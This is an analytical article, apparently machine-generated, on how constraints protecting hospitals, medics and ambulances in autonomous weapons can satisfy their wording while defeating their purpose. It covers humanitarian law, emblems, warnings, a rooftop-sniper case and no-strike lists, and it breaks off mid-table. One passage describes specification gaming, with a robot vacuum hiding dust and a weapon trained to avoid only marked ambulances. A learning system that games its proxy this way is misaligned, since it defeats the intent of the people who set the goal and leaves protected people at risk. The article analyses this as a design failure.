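# Rules protecting hospitals, medics and ambulances in autonomous weapons: how they can be met on paper and fail in purpose

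## Who is protected, and what an autonomous weapon does

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, protects hospitals, medical staff, ambulances and the wounded more strongly than ordinary civilians and civilian property. Lawyers call this specific protection. Some designers have proposed building it into autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The result would be a protected-target constraint, a rule in the weapon or in the procedures for using it that is meant to stop attacks on medical and similar targets.

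A hypothetical case shows how such a rule can fail. An army forbids a weapon to strike "vehicles showing a red cross". An ambulance comes down a wet track with mud covering the crosses on its sides and roof. The weapon's sensors detect no red cross, only something with the size and heat of a troop carrier, so the weapon fires and kills the patient and crew. The log would show that the weapon followed its rule, even though the rule existed only to prevent such deaths.

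### Protected persons, hospitals and transports

The protection comes from several treaties. Of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the First (GC I in the table below) covers the wounded and the medical services of armies on land, and the Fourth (GC IV) covers civilians, including civilian hospitals. Additional Protocol I of 1977 (AP I) set common definitions for military and civilian medical care in wars between states. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this law and assists victims of war. *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (Gillard, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, reports general agreement that the Protocol's main medical definitions also apply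 in civil wars.

| Category | Who or what belongs to it | Main articles | Distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded and sick | Anyone, soldier or civilian, who needs medical care and refrains from any act of hostility | GC I 12; GC IV 16; AP I 8, 10 | None |
| Military medical units | Hospitals and posts of the armed forces, fixed or mobile | GC I 19; AP I 8, 12 | Red cross, crescent or crystal |
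| Civilian medical units | Hospitals and similar units that belong to a party to the conflict or have its recognition and authorisation | GC IV 18; AP I 8, 12 | Red cross, crescent or crystal |
| Medical personnel | People whom a party has assigned exclusively to medical work or to running medical units and transports | GC I 24; GC IV 20; AP I 8, 15 | Red cross, crescent or crystal |
| Medical transports | Any vehicle that a party assigns exclusively to medical transport and keeps under its control | GC I 35; GC IV 21; AP I 8, 21 | Red cross, crescent or crystal |
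| Civil defence | Fire-fighting, rescue and other listed humanitarian tasks | AP I 61–67 | Blue triangle on orange |
| Police | No class of their own; normally civilians | AP I 50, 52 | None |

Most of the difficulty is in the second column. The law sets no minimum severity for a wound or illness, and it counts newborn babies and expectant mothers among the wounded and sick. A soldier whom the enemy could lawfully shoot becomes protected as soon as he needs care and stops fighting. He still wears the same uniform and carries no sign, so a rule about red crosses protects him only if he is in a marked vehicle.

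Medical personnel need a formal assignment from a party to the conflict to have specific protection, and a licence to practise medicine is not enough. A surgeon who works for a private charity without such an assignment lacks that protection, but she is still a civilian, and nobody may target her unless she takes a direct part in hostilities. Article 12 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* similarly requires civilian hospitals to belong to a party or have its authorisation. Gillard explains that this requirement is meant to keep some authority responsible for preventing abuse. She found little sign that states follow the procedure, though many seem willing as a matter of policy to treat all healthcare facilities alike. A flat where doctors treat casualties also lacks specific protection and has only the general protection of a civilian object.

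Any vehicle counts as a medical transport, even if it doesn't look like an ambulance, while a party to the conflict assigns it exclusively to medical use and controls it. The assignment can be short, so a delivery van can be a medical transport for a day and then an ordinary civilian vehicle again. A neighbour's car carrying a bleeding man is not a medical transport, but the car is a civilian object and the man has the protection given to the wounded.

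A constraint that covers only people and objects with specific protection as medical leaves out others that the weapon must not attack. The charity surgeon, the kitchen-table clinic and the neighbour's car all fall outside the medical categories, but deliberately attacking any of them would still be unlawful.

### Ambulances, fire engines and police cars

An ambulance, a fire engine and a police car are all "emergency vehicles" in road traffic law, but each comes under a different set of rules in the law of war, even when they attend the same burning building.

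The ambulance is a medical transport if it meets the conditions above. The fire engine normally falls under civil defence, which the Protocol defines by the work, not the organisation doing it. The ICRC's *Civil Defence in International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists fifteen tasks, including fire-fighting, rescue, evacuation, decontamination and first aid. Civilians who do this work for a state civil defence organisation, or at the state's call and under its control, have a right to respect and protection while they are doing only that work, even for a short time. Soldiers doing this work are protected too, but only if they are assigned to it permanently and exclusively, stay on their own state's territory, carry only light individual weapons, and constantly display the civil defence sign, an equilateral blue triangle on an orange ground. A constraint that covers only the red cross, crescent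 and crystal would miss vehicles marked with the civil defence sign.

Police cars have no special category of protection. Police are ordinarily civilians and their cars civilian objects, so they have the general protection given to both. But a state may incorporate an armed law-enforcement agency into its armed forces, and its members then become combatants. The fifteen civil defence tasks also include emergency help in restoring and maintaining order in distressed areas, so officers whom the state assigns only to that task could arguably claim civil defence protection while the assignment lasts. The legal status of identical police vans can therefore differ between countries and change from week to week.

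Flashing blue lights do not reliably identify ambulances. Among aircraft, the ICRC's *Annex I (to the Protocol I)* (1977), the technical annex on identification, reserves the flashing blue light for medical ones. But the amended text, reproduced in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, lets other road vehicles use blue lights unless the warring parties agree otherwise. A constraint built on blue lights would therefore protect a police van incorporated into the army but not an ambulance driving without lights to avoid attention.

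### To respect and to protect

The treaties impose two duties towards medical care. The duty to respect it forbids belligerents to attack the wounded or the people, units and vehicles that care for them. Rao and Breitegger, legal advisers at the ICRC, explain that it also forbids other military interference with a hospital's work and misuse of the hospital for military purposes. Deliberately cutting off a hospital's water or electricity breaches this duty even if nobody fires a shot.

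Protection requires action from belligerents, who must collect the wounded, keep looters out of hospitals, and do what they can to help medical work continue, for example by keeping an access road open or letting ambulances through checkpoints quickly. Gillard describes this as an obligation of means, which requires a party to do what is feasible in the circumstances. That may be less than patients need.

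Neither duty amounts to immunity. An attack on a military objective may lawfully damage a clinic next door if the attacker has taken feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A hospital can also lose its specific protection if it is misused and a warning goes unheeded. Gillard thinks calling the protection absolute is harmful because it makes every lawful exception look like proof that the law has collapsed.

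A rule such as "do not strike ambulances" covers one part of the duty to respect and none of the duty to protect. A weapon could spare every ambulance in a district for a month and still stop the ambulance service, if it patrolled the only road to the hospital and drivers refused to take that road. A doctor in Ethiopia's West Gojjam Zone told Human Rights Watch, in testimony that Gillard quotes, that his hospital's ambulance was essentially "non-operational" because the drivers would no longer fetch patients. They feared that one side or the other would stop them and accuse them of carrying enemy fighters.

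### What the emblem does

The protective emblems are the red cross, red crescent and red crystal on a white ground. They show that a person or object is protected, but they do not create the protection. Article 42 of the First Geneva Convention, as reproduced in the ICRC's *Emblem*, allows the flag to fly only over medical units already entitled to respect under the Convention, and only with the consent of the military authorities. The ambulance in the opening case therefore kept its full legal status even though mud covered its emblem.

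No one has to display the emblem, either. Armies sometimes leave it off frontline medical posts because it would give away a camouflaged position. After a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel, Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that medics stop displaying it because they believed it had become a danger to them. Gillard reports that some medical organisations in recent wars have reached the same conclusion. The rule about "vehicles showing a red cross" would therefore also fail for a clean ambulance whose crew had painted out the cross for their own safety.

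The emblem can also appear on things that have no specific protection. Somebody with no right to it can paint it on an ammunition truck, and National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies also use it to show affiliation, which implies no claim to specific protection. Where the emblem is genuine, its visibility is partly a matter of choice. Under the ICRC's annex, it should be as large as appropriate and visible from as many directions and as far away as possible, but materials that make it recognisable to technical means of detection are optional.

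Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection, even if they see no protective sign. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists this among the main obligations that bear on autonomous weapons. The absence of a red cross may be one piece of evidence in that verification, but the rule in the opening case required no other.

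### From activation to strike

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defines them as weapon systems that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Many states and researchers use a similar definition.

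After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a general pattern such as the shape, infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and a mine with a pressure plate can carry out the same steps with a spring. Its target profile is a weight, so it can't distinguish a stretcher-bearer from a rifleman who weighs about the same.

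Unlike with other weapons, the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know in advance when or where it will strike. A supervisor may be able to step in, as Bruun and colleagues note, but by default the weapon proceeds without human input. In the ICRC's view, the legal judgement therefore has to be made at activation and cover every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. On this view, an officer who activates a weapon at six in the morning must already have considered that an ambulance may drive through the area at eleven.

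A target profile describes a type of object and cannot capture what the object is used for. Armies often build armoured ambulances on the chassis of their troop carriers, so the two can share a shape, an engine and a heat signature. To compensate, a protected-target constraint adds a second comparison that can only block a strike. An ambulance that the weapon encounters is therefore in danger when it fits the target profile and the constraint does not identify it as protected.

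If one ambulance in twenty fits the profile and the constraint misses one in ten of those (both numbers are invented), the weapon would attack one ambulance in two hundred. If the designers measured the miss rate on ambulances in general, it will probably be too low for the ones that fit a military profile, because those are the armoured, camouflaged and dirty ambulances that are also hardest to recognise as medical.

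A decision-support system is software that helps people find or choose targets but does not itself release force. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such tools, as well as weapons whose autonomy extends only to navigation or to locking on to a target that a person has already picked. With the autonomous weapon, nobody had a chance to look at the muddy ambulance and doubt that it was a target. If the ambulance had appeared on a decision-support screen, an officer would have had that chance, though perhaps only for a moment.

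Battlefield reports often don't make clear whether the weapon or an operator selected the target, especially for loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Some models can select the target themselves, and others wait for an operator. In March 2025 loitering munitions struck a hospital in Zolochiv, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, on two days, and at least five hit another in Krasnopillia, in the Sumy region. The United Nations human rights office, whose account Gillard quotes, took the repetition as a sign that the attacks may have been deliberate. Nothing in that account suggests that the munitions selected the hospitals themselves, so the strikes are not evidence that a constraint in an autonomous weapon failed.

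Autonomous weapons are now mostly used far from ambulances. According to the ICRC, which has asked states to negotiate new binding limits, militaries typically use them against incoming missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Examples are close-in guns that defend ships and active protection systems for armoured vehicles. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. Mines are the major exception, and the harm they did led states to adopt treaties that restrict or ban them.

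These habits have probably protected medical services better than any recognition software could, because ambulances are rarely near the targets of weapons such as anti-ship missiles. But habits can change, and the ICRC sees military investment moving towards more types of target, more situations of use, swarms, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. A weapon that searches a road for vehicles will regularly encounter ambulances. This shift strengthens the case for a protected-target constraint and increases the damage a bad one can do.

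### Proxies and specification gaming

The army in the opening case relied on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a rule is about. Medical transport is a legal status that depends on an assignment, a controlling authority and exclusive use. A camera cannot observe any of these, but it can detect a red cross. Any constraint that works through sensors will need a similar proxy, and a better one will match the legal status more closely but not perfectly.

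Specification gaming means satisfying a stated rule or score in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learns by trial and error, and its maker scores it on how little dust its camera sees at the end of each run. The maker wants a clean floor and uses visible dust as a proxy. Pushing dust under the sofa earns the same score as sucking it up and takes less time, so the robot may well settle on pushing, without any intention to cheat.

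Accidents, such as mud covering an ambulance's emblem, only occasionally expose the weakness of using markings as a proxy for protected status. Incentives expose it far more often. Training that rewards a weapon for hits and penalises only hits on marked ambulances does not teach it caution around unmarked ones. The same problem can arise without software. A headquarters that counts only strikes on marked vehicles as violations can report none for a month in which its forces hit unmarked ambulances.

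A constraint should therefore be judged by whether it achieves its purpose, which is that protected people are not harmed and care continues, rather than by its wording. This test is in one respect stricter than the law. A strike on a military objective can lawfully wreck the clinic beside it if the attacker took every feasible precaution and the expected harm was not excessive. If that clinic had the district's only operating theatre, its patients have lost their care and the constraint has failed in its purpose, even though nobody broke the law.

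## Writing the legal protection as a rule that can be checked

The simplest protected-target constraint would forbid every strike on a hospital, whatever anyone did inside it. The law does permit some attacks, so a designer who wants the constraint to follow the law has to write down when protection ends. The ICRC's *Article 19* (1949) gives the treaty text for civilian hospitals. Protection ends only if someone uses the hospital, outside its humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. Additional Protocol I adds conditions that apply to attacks in general. Together they allow an attack on a medical unit only if all of the following hold when the weapon strikes:

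1. Someone is using the unit for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function.
2. The attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and it has gone unheeded.
3. The unit, or the part of it under attack, is a military objective.
4. The expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
5. The attacker has taken all feasible precautions.

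A rule of this form, which logicians call a conjunction, fails if any one condition fails, so a checker who finds that nobody sent a warning can stop there. Uncertainty also accumulates across the conditions. If a targeting staff were 90 per cent sure of each of the five, and its errors were independent, it could be only 59 per cent sure that all of them were met.

Public justifications for attacks on hospitals often address only misuse. Jourdan's article *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2026) cites the Russian bombing of a maternity hospital in Mariupol in March 2022. The justification was that members of the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian unit, were inside. Even if that was true, and they were not there as patients, it did not show that the other four conditions were met. This was an ordinary air strike, but an autonomous weapon would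 skip the same four conditions if its constraint had only a single entry for "misused".

The conditions differ in who can judge them and in how long an answer stays good.

| Condition | Who could judge it | From what information | How fast the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | Commander and intelligence staff; hospital managers can confirm or explain | Observation, intercepted signals, the hospital's own account | Seconds for gunfire, weeks for stored weapons |
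| Unheeded warning | Whoever sent the warning and receives the replies | The message, its recipients, the deadline, what happens afterwards | At any moment, because the misuse may stop |
| Military objective | Commander with a legal adviser | Present use of the particular rooms, state of the battle | As soon as the use ends or the fighting moves away |
| Harm not excessive | Commander with medical and civil information | Patients present, services offered, other working hospitals | Hours, or at once if another hospital closes |
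| Feasible precautions | Commander and weapon operators | Other weapons, troops and methods at hand | Until impact, because the duty to cancel continues |

A sensor on the weapon could supply only a fraction of what the third column lists. The fourth condition can change without any visible change at the target. Gillard notes that damage that was proportionate early in a war may not be later, when fewer hospitals in the area still work.

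### Harmful acts and warnings

The treaties do not define acts harmful to the enemy, but they list things that don't count as such acts. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries may guard the building. Small arms taken from the wounded may be kept in a storeroom until someone collects them, and wounded fighters may fill the wards. Any of these could look like military use on camera. Gillard gives an example that would mislead a signals sensor. After a battle, many wounded soldiers arrive at a hospital with their phones, and an enemy tracking those phones sees what looks like a communications unit.

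Sometimes whether an act counts as harmful depends only on its purpose. An ambulance that breaks down on a bridge and blocks an advancing column keeps its protection, as Jourdan explains, but a crew that parks there to block the column may be committing a harmful act, and the two ambulances look the same from the air. Lawyers disagree about how much intent matters. Rao and Breitegger report the ICRC's reading, which covers acts whose purpose or effect is to harm the enemy by helping or hindering military operations. *Critique of the ICRC*, a legal commentary, requires that the act be intended to cause harm and treats the warning as one way of finding out whether it was.

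A warning is easier to check than intent because it leaves a record. Gillard says a warning is meant to let someone investigate the alleged conduct and stop it, so it has to describe the conduct in enough detail, including where and when it occurs. "Military operations in the hospital" is too vague. The treaties do not specify a recipient, but she would send the warning to everyone who might be able to act: the hospital's managers, the authority that authorised the hospital, and the force misusing it. The managers need the most detail, while the opposing force can receive a more general version that does not expose the sender's intelligence. In Yemen, a belligerent told a medical organisation that fighters had gathered near one of its facilities, and the managers persuaded the fighters to move.

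A reasonable time limit depends on the threat. Weapons hidden in a quiet district justify a longer limit than gunfire does. Gillard would let an ambulance carrying both patients and weapons finish its journey, but would give almost no time to one whose occupants are attacking. Once the limit has passed, the party that gave the warning need not respond immediately, but the harmful act must still be going on when it does. A constraint that stores "warning expired" as a permanent fact, without checking whether the act is still going on, therefore misstates the law.

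Anyone writing the rule must take a side in two disputes about the warning. The first is whether troops under fire must give one. The treaties make no exception for them, and Rao and Breitegger hold that military necessity can never waive the warning, even though giving it sacrifices surprise. Gillard reports, however, that some military manuals waive it for troops answering fire from a medical facility. The second dispute is whether the time limit should allow patients to leave if the misuse can't be stopped. Some legal literature, including the ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Convention, suggests that it should. Gillard objects that the treaties don't mention evacuation, that moving patients is dangerous, and that usually only part of a hospital has lost protection. If a specification only requires engineers to "comply with the warning requirement", they have to make both choices themselves.

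Engineers can learn little from past practice. Gillard found no reports of warnings before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar, and the warnings that Israel made public in Gaza did not identify the alleged acts clearly enough. An engineer who treated past strikes as correct examples would be copying decisions that mostly skipped the second condition. In the ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission identification of issues and good practices* (2026), humanitarian medical practitioners name the loss of protection, including warnings, among the rules that most urgently need good-faith interpretation. Commanders can also issue a warning as a mere formality, and a "sent" flag in a database would not show that they had.

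### Why misuse does not by itself make a hospital a target

The first and third conditions are separate, because a harmful act does not necessarily turn the hospital into a military objective. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocols merged them, and its 2016 commentary on the First Convention still found it "hard to conceive" of a harmful act that would not make the hospital a military objective. Jourdan's notes list American, Danish, French and New Zealand military manuals that do not clearly separate the two conditions.

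Jourdan argues that a medical unit has both specific protection and the general protection of a civilian object, and loses each under different conditions. If the unit loses its specific protection, the enemy no longer has a duty to respect and protect it, and may interfere with its work. Violence against the unit remains unlawful until it also meets both parts of the definition of a military objective, which require that it contribute to military action and that attacking it offer a military advantage.

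An act can be harmful to the enemy without contributing enough to military action to make a hospital a military objective. If a hospital requires its staff to hand out leaflets urging patients to enlist, it helps one army recruit, but too indirectly to become a target. Gillard gives the example of a tunnel network that draws electricity and telecommunications from the hospital above it. She thinks this is harmful but probably doesn't make the relevant parts of the hospital military objectives.

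Even when there has been a harmful act, an attack is unlawful if its military advantage is absent or speculative. Jourdan imagines a medical outpost far from the fighting where an armed group has hidden obsolete radios that nobody uses. Hiding them may be a harmful act, but destroying them would gain the attacker nothing. In another case, an attacker confirms that a hospital basement contains communications equipment and knows that the same enemy ran front-line operations from underground in an earlier war. But hospitals often use such equipment too. Without evidence of present military use, the advantage of destroying the basement is speculative, and the attack is unlawful.

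Shielding military targets is the hardest case for the argument. Suppose an army moves a field hospital next to an ammunition dump so that the enemy will hesitate to bomb the dump. Jourdan accepts that this is a harmful act but denies that it makes the hospital a military objective, because the hospital adds nothing to the army's firepower, mobility or intelligence. Its only effect is legal, since it raises the civilian harm that the enemy must weigh before bombing the dump. If that effect were enough to make it a military objective, an attacker could destroy a hospital simply because the law required him to take it into account.

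When fighters bring a rocket launcher to an existing hospital, Jourdan thinks the hospital has committed no harmful act, because nobody has done anything with the hospital itself. He presents this as his own view, and it puts the case outside the treaty ban on using medical units as shields. Gillard reads the ban as covering such placement. Both regard the conduct as unlawful and deny that a breach of the ban releases the other side from its own duties.

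A rule that merges the test for harmful acts with the test for military objectives leaves out the responses between leaving a hospital alone and attacking it. Jourdan lists several: searching for weapons, seizing a vehicle used for spying, and disrupting transmissions. A constraint whose only outputs are "protected" and "target" cannot produce any of these responses. The merger also tends to enlarge the target. Gillard and Jourdan agree that normally only the misused part of a hospital becomes a military objective, perhaps one building or the rooms where fighters keep weapons. Someone who merges the tests in the opposite direction, assuming that a military objective needs no special treatment, will skip the warning.

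The gap between the conditions may be narrow in practice. Jourdan concedes that ending a harmful act will often bring a definite military advantage, and most of his cases are hypothetical. Gillard also records an opposing view that only hostile acts end specific protection, which would make the first condition the narrower one. But surveillance picks up things like unused radios and ambiguous basement equipment, so a weapon may encounter cases in this gap more often than a lawyer would. A reviewer can check the system's records for signs that the two conditions have been merged, such as a single entry for "protection lost", or coordinates for a whole hospital when the evidence concerns one room.

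### Doubt and the return of protection

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when they are unsure of that person's status. Article 52 sets the same presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, when there is doubt about whether they contribute to military action. Jourdan cites a parallel principle for conduct, that attackers who doubt whether an act is harmful should treat it as harmless.

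Under the presumption, a programmer must write the rule as "hold fire unless the evidence shows a military objective", not as "hold fire if the evidence shows a hospital". The two versions give the same answer for a clearly marked hospital and for a tank in firing position, but different answers for an unmarked clinic or a school that became an emergency hospital last night. If a strike log lists "no protected object detected" as the reason for firing, the system used the wrong version.

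No treaty specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. According to the ICRC, the attacker must assess whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack in the particular situation. Software needs a threshold, and a designer who sets it at 95 per cent confidence is making a policy choice that the law leaves open. The same score can be acceptable for attacking an isolated radar but reckless for attacking a building full of beds.

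The treaties also don't settle whether protection returns when misuse stops. Gillard favours a loss that lasts only as long as the harmful act. But if fighters keep coming back, she would let an opponent treat the incidents as continuing conduct and expect a more significant measure before protection returns. Rao and Breitegger agree that repeated misuse erodes trust but would not rule out recovery. The dispute is less dangerous because, as Jourdan points out, even a hospital that had permanently lost specific protection would still have to be a military objective at the time of the attack, and past misuse doesn't make it one.

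### A sniper on the roof

Suppose an autonomous weapon is circling over a city district, and its constraint on attacking hospitals includes the rule "hostile fire cancels protection". A sniper fires from a hospital roof and then leaves. The table compares this rule with one that requires all the conditions for losing protection to be met. The army's five-minute time limit is invented for this example.

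| Time | Event | "Hostile fire cancels protection" | Full conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The hospital is working normally | Blocks a strike | Blocks: no harmful act |
| 10:02 | A sniper on the east roof fires at a patrol | Allows a strike on the building | Blocks: no warning |
| 10:03 | Headquarters phones the hospital and uses a loudspeaker: firing from the east roof must stop by 10:08 | Allows | Blocks: time limit still running |
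| 10:05 | The sniper fires his last shot | Allows | Blocks: time limit still running |
| 10:06 | He leaves by a back staircase, unseen from outside | Allows | Blocks: harmful act over |
| 10:08 | The deadline passes in silence | Allows | Blocks: no sign of continuing misuse |
| 10:15 | The weapon comes within range | Strikes | Blocks |

The strike at 10:15 kills patients on the top floor while the sniper is several streets away. The log would correctly record hostile fire from that building. The crude rule still allowed the strike because it had no provision for restoring protection. Rao and Breitegger state that the law permits no military response against the medical facility once harmful acts cease.

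Adding an expiry time would not fix the rule. If protection returned ten minutes after the last shot, the weapon could still strike until 10:15, nine minutes after the sniper left. It would also still target the building instead of the roof position, without taking the patients into account.

Requiring all the conditions to hold at once appears to leave a patrol under fire for several minutes with no lawful reply, but how long depends on the disputed points about warnings. Under the manuals that waive the warning, the soldiers could return fire at 10:02. Without a waiver, they could still set a much shorter limit, since Gillard accepts that gunfire justifies one. If headquarters had allowed one minute instead of five, the limit would have expired at 10:04, and the first three conditions would have held for the roof position until the sniper left at 10:06. Proportionality and precautions would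 then favour something like aimed rifle fire over a munition that could bring down the ward below. Neither the waiver nor the shorter limit would make the strike at 10:15 lawful.

Between 10:06 and 10:15 nobody outside knew that the sniper had left. An officer watching the roof would have seen only that the firing had stopped, and might have called the hospital again. But the weapon's user had made the last legal judgement when activating it, before the sniper climbed the stairs.

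### Whether such judgements can be encoded

The ICRC makes two arguments against leaving these judgements to a weapon. The first is that the legal definitions depend on context and values, and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The second is that commanders have to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, so they may use it only against types of target whose legal status will probably not change before the strike. The ICRC thinks this limits such weapons more or less to military objectives by nature, such as radars, warships and tanks. By contrast, a civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a military objective only while it carries them, and its shape is the same before and after.

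Even if the rule cannot be reduced entirely to formulas, some of its conditions can be reduced to facts that software can record, such as whether anyone sent a warning and whether the deadline has passed. Other conditions depend on words like "reasonable", "definite" and "excessive". In the sniper case, the choice between one minute and five decided whether any attack could be lawful, and no calculation from sensor data would have settled it. Armies already turn such words into instructions for soldiers, and those instructions also lose some of the context. The difficulty of encoding a judgement does not show that a machine must apply it worse than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier.

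The argument about stable status is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the software is. Even a perfect lawyer advising the commander at six in the morning could not know whether someone would misuse a particular hospital at eleven, or whether the misuse would stop five minutes later. Better recognition at six would not help, because those events have not happened yet. Having the weapon judge the hospital's status later would not meet the ICRC's objection either, because the ICRC holds that the law places the duty to judge on people.

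However, attacks on military objectives by nature, the category the ICRC treats as safe, are more dangerous for medical services than for most civilians. The category includes armoured personnel carriers, which armoured ambulances can closely resemble. The ICRC correctly claims only that these attacks carry a lower risk, but the remaining risk falls heavily on those ambulances.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood 2026, Texas National Security Review) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, the duty to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only the lawful ones. In Wood's view, the duty binds the people who attack, and their weapons don't have to be able to make the distinction themselves. A bomb can't tell a soldier from a cleaner, yet nobody concludes that all bombs are illegal. The commander has to choose when and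 where to use a bomb, and Wood sees no reason to require more of an autonomous weapon.

He illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work among the soldiers. He assumes the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone, and that choosing the bomb would be illegal because the drone is expected to do less harm.

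The comparison is persuasive in this case, since it is unfair to condemn the drone for predictable errors while accepting a bomb that kills more of the same people. But the example favours the drone, because the commander has picked a specific building, knows roughly who is inside and confines the drone to it. A weapon that searches a road for vehicles is not confined to a known building, so its user cannot count the people at risk in the same way. Wood's tally also covers only civilians. Military medics and wounded soldiers wear combat dress, so the drone would shoot any it found in the command centre's first-aid room. The bomb would kill them too, but a commander who relied on the tally would not know to take them into account.

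Wood and the ICRC disagree about what counts as an attack. The ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages an object as an attack that must be lawful. If a user activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, the ICRC calls the result an indiscriminate attack. Wood holds that only people attack and that the weapon merely executes a process after launch, so he counts its mistakes as part of the incidental harm that the commander weighed beforehand. He would allow an anti-tank weapon near construction vehicles if destroying the armour mattered enough, no available weapon was more discriminating, and the risk to civilians was not excessive.

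This definition affects whether a commander may activate the weapon when an armoured ambulance might use the same road. On the ICRC's view, a foreseeable chance that the ambulance will trigger the weapon is a reason not to activate it there. Wood would let the commander accept that chance after weighing it against the expected military advantage. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what constitutes an attack, so neither side can claim that the text settles the matter. Wood accepts that his position requires the user to know how often the weapon will make this mistake, and says that less predictable systems will have fewer lawful uses. Without a measured miss rate for armoured ambulances in that kind of terrain, a commander cannot estimate the civilian harm to be weighed.

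The disagreement matters much less for hospitals. Jourdan shows that a medical unit can become open to attack only through its use, and a target profile cannot track a status that depends on use. The warning is also a practical obstacle, because it has to reach a particular hospital before the strike, and a commander who doesn't know which building the weapon will select cannot give it. The user of a bomb has the same duty and can fulfil it, so this is not a special standard for autonomous weapons. Wood himself accepts that some weapons are unusable in some settings.

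The safest rule for an autonomous weapon therefore has no branch that lifts protection. The weapon would treat whatever it recognised as medical as off limits for the whole mission, and people using other means would handle the rare case in which all five conditions held. An army would give up little, because Gillard expects that only a very limited operation against a misused hospital is ever likely to be lawful.

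## Keeping a list of places that must not be struck

Hospitals stay in one place, so an army can look up their locations rather than having to recognise them from the air. A no-strike list is a database of places that forces must not attack, and targeting staff check it before a strike. An autonomous weapon could also check the list and hold fire if its aim point matched a listed location.

The US military set out its procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all American forces. The 2015 edition replaced one from 2012, and the Joint Chiefs have since replaced it too, so some details below may have changed.

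### How a site gets onto the list

Military units, intelligence agencies, allied forces and other government departments can nominate a site. Aid organisations take part through humanitarian notification, telling a warring party where their hospitals, offices or vehicles are so that it will not attack them. They usually have no access to the American database, so somebody on the military side has to enter what they send. The instruction tells commands to expect this information by fax, phone, e-mail or personal visit.

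A nomination should include the site's name, coordinates and outline, how many people are there, and their working hours if known. The outline matters because hospitals are large, and if the database holds only a point at the centre of the compound, a bomb aimed at a ward 100 metres away may not register as a conflict. Under the instruction, the information should be as accurate as it would be for a military target. The instruction ranks the sources of coordinates, with stereo imagery first, and rules out images with a resolution of five or ten metres as too coarse for the software that estimates collateral damage.

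Each site also gets a code for its function, such as 43410 for hospitals, 43420 for clinics and 43450 for blood banks. Staff produce the first draft of a no-strike list by searching the database for protected codes, so a hospital with the wrong code will not appear in that draft, even if its coordinates are correct. Civilian and military medical facilities are in Category I, the more sensitive group, along with schools and refugee camps. Fire stations, police stations and civil defence facilities are in Category II. These codes all describe facilities, so none of them covers ambulances.

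The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supervises the organisations that maintain these records, checks nominations for common database errors. It looks for coordinates that only mark a city centre, several numbers for the same site, names that don't match their numbers, and wrong codes. Duplicates are dangerous because someone may correct one record and leave the other unchanged. A command can add a site to the list before these checks are finished, which the instruction calls "a prudent action" if the site is at risk.

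### Checking a strike and removing an entry

Commands keep a separate list of targets they may attack. Whenever either list changes, staff must check for places that appear on both. They must also check each target that comes up during fighting against the latest no-strike list. A clinic inside a barracks gets its own entry, even though it may share an identification number with the barracks. Staff must assume it still treats patients unless they have confirmed otherwise.

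Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can change a site's status. Staff then add a second record with a "hostile" function code, take the site off the no-strike list, put it on the target list, and document the time and the reason. The original medical code stays in the database. Forces may attack without first completing this paperwork only if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the site.

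The procedure is a poor model for software. While the hostile code is in effect, the command has the option of striking the site. The instruction recommends periodic reviews, but the code does not lapse when the misuse stops. If the site shows no sign of returning to its old function after twelve months, commands should work towards deleting the protected record. The duty to warn hospitals appears in a footnote but not in the steps for changing the code. A legal adviser can supply what the code leaves out, but an autonomous weapon that only read the list would still treat a hospital as unprotected a month after a sniper had left it.

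### How a strike can pass the check

A protected place can come under attack even when staff follow the procedure. The table lists the usual ways this happens, each with a sign that a reviewer could look for before anyone fires.

| What is wrong | Why the check finds no conflict | Sign |
|---|---|---|
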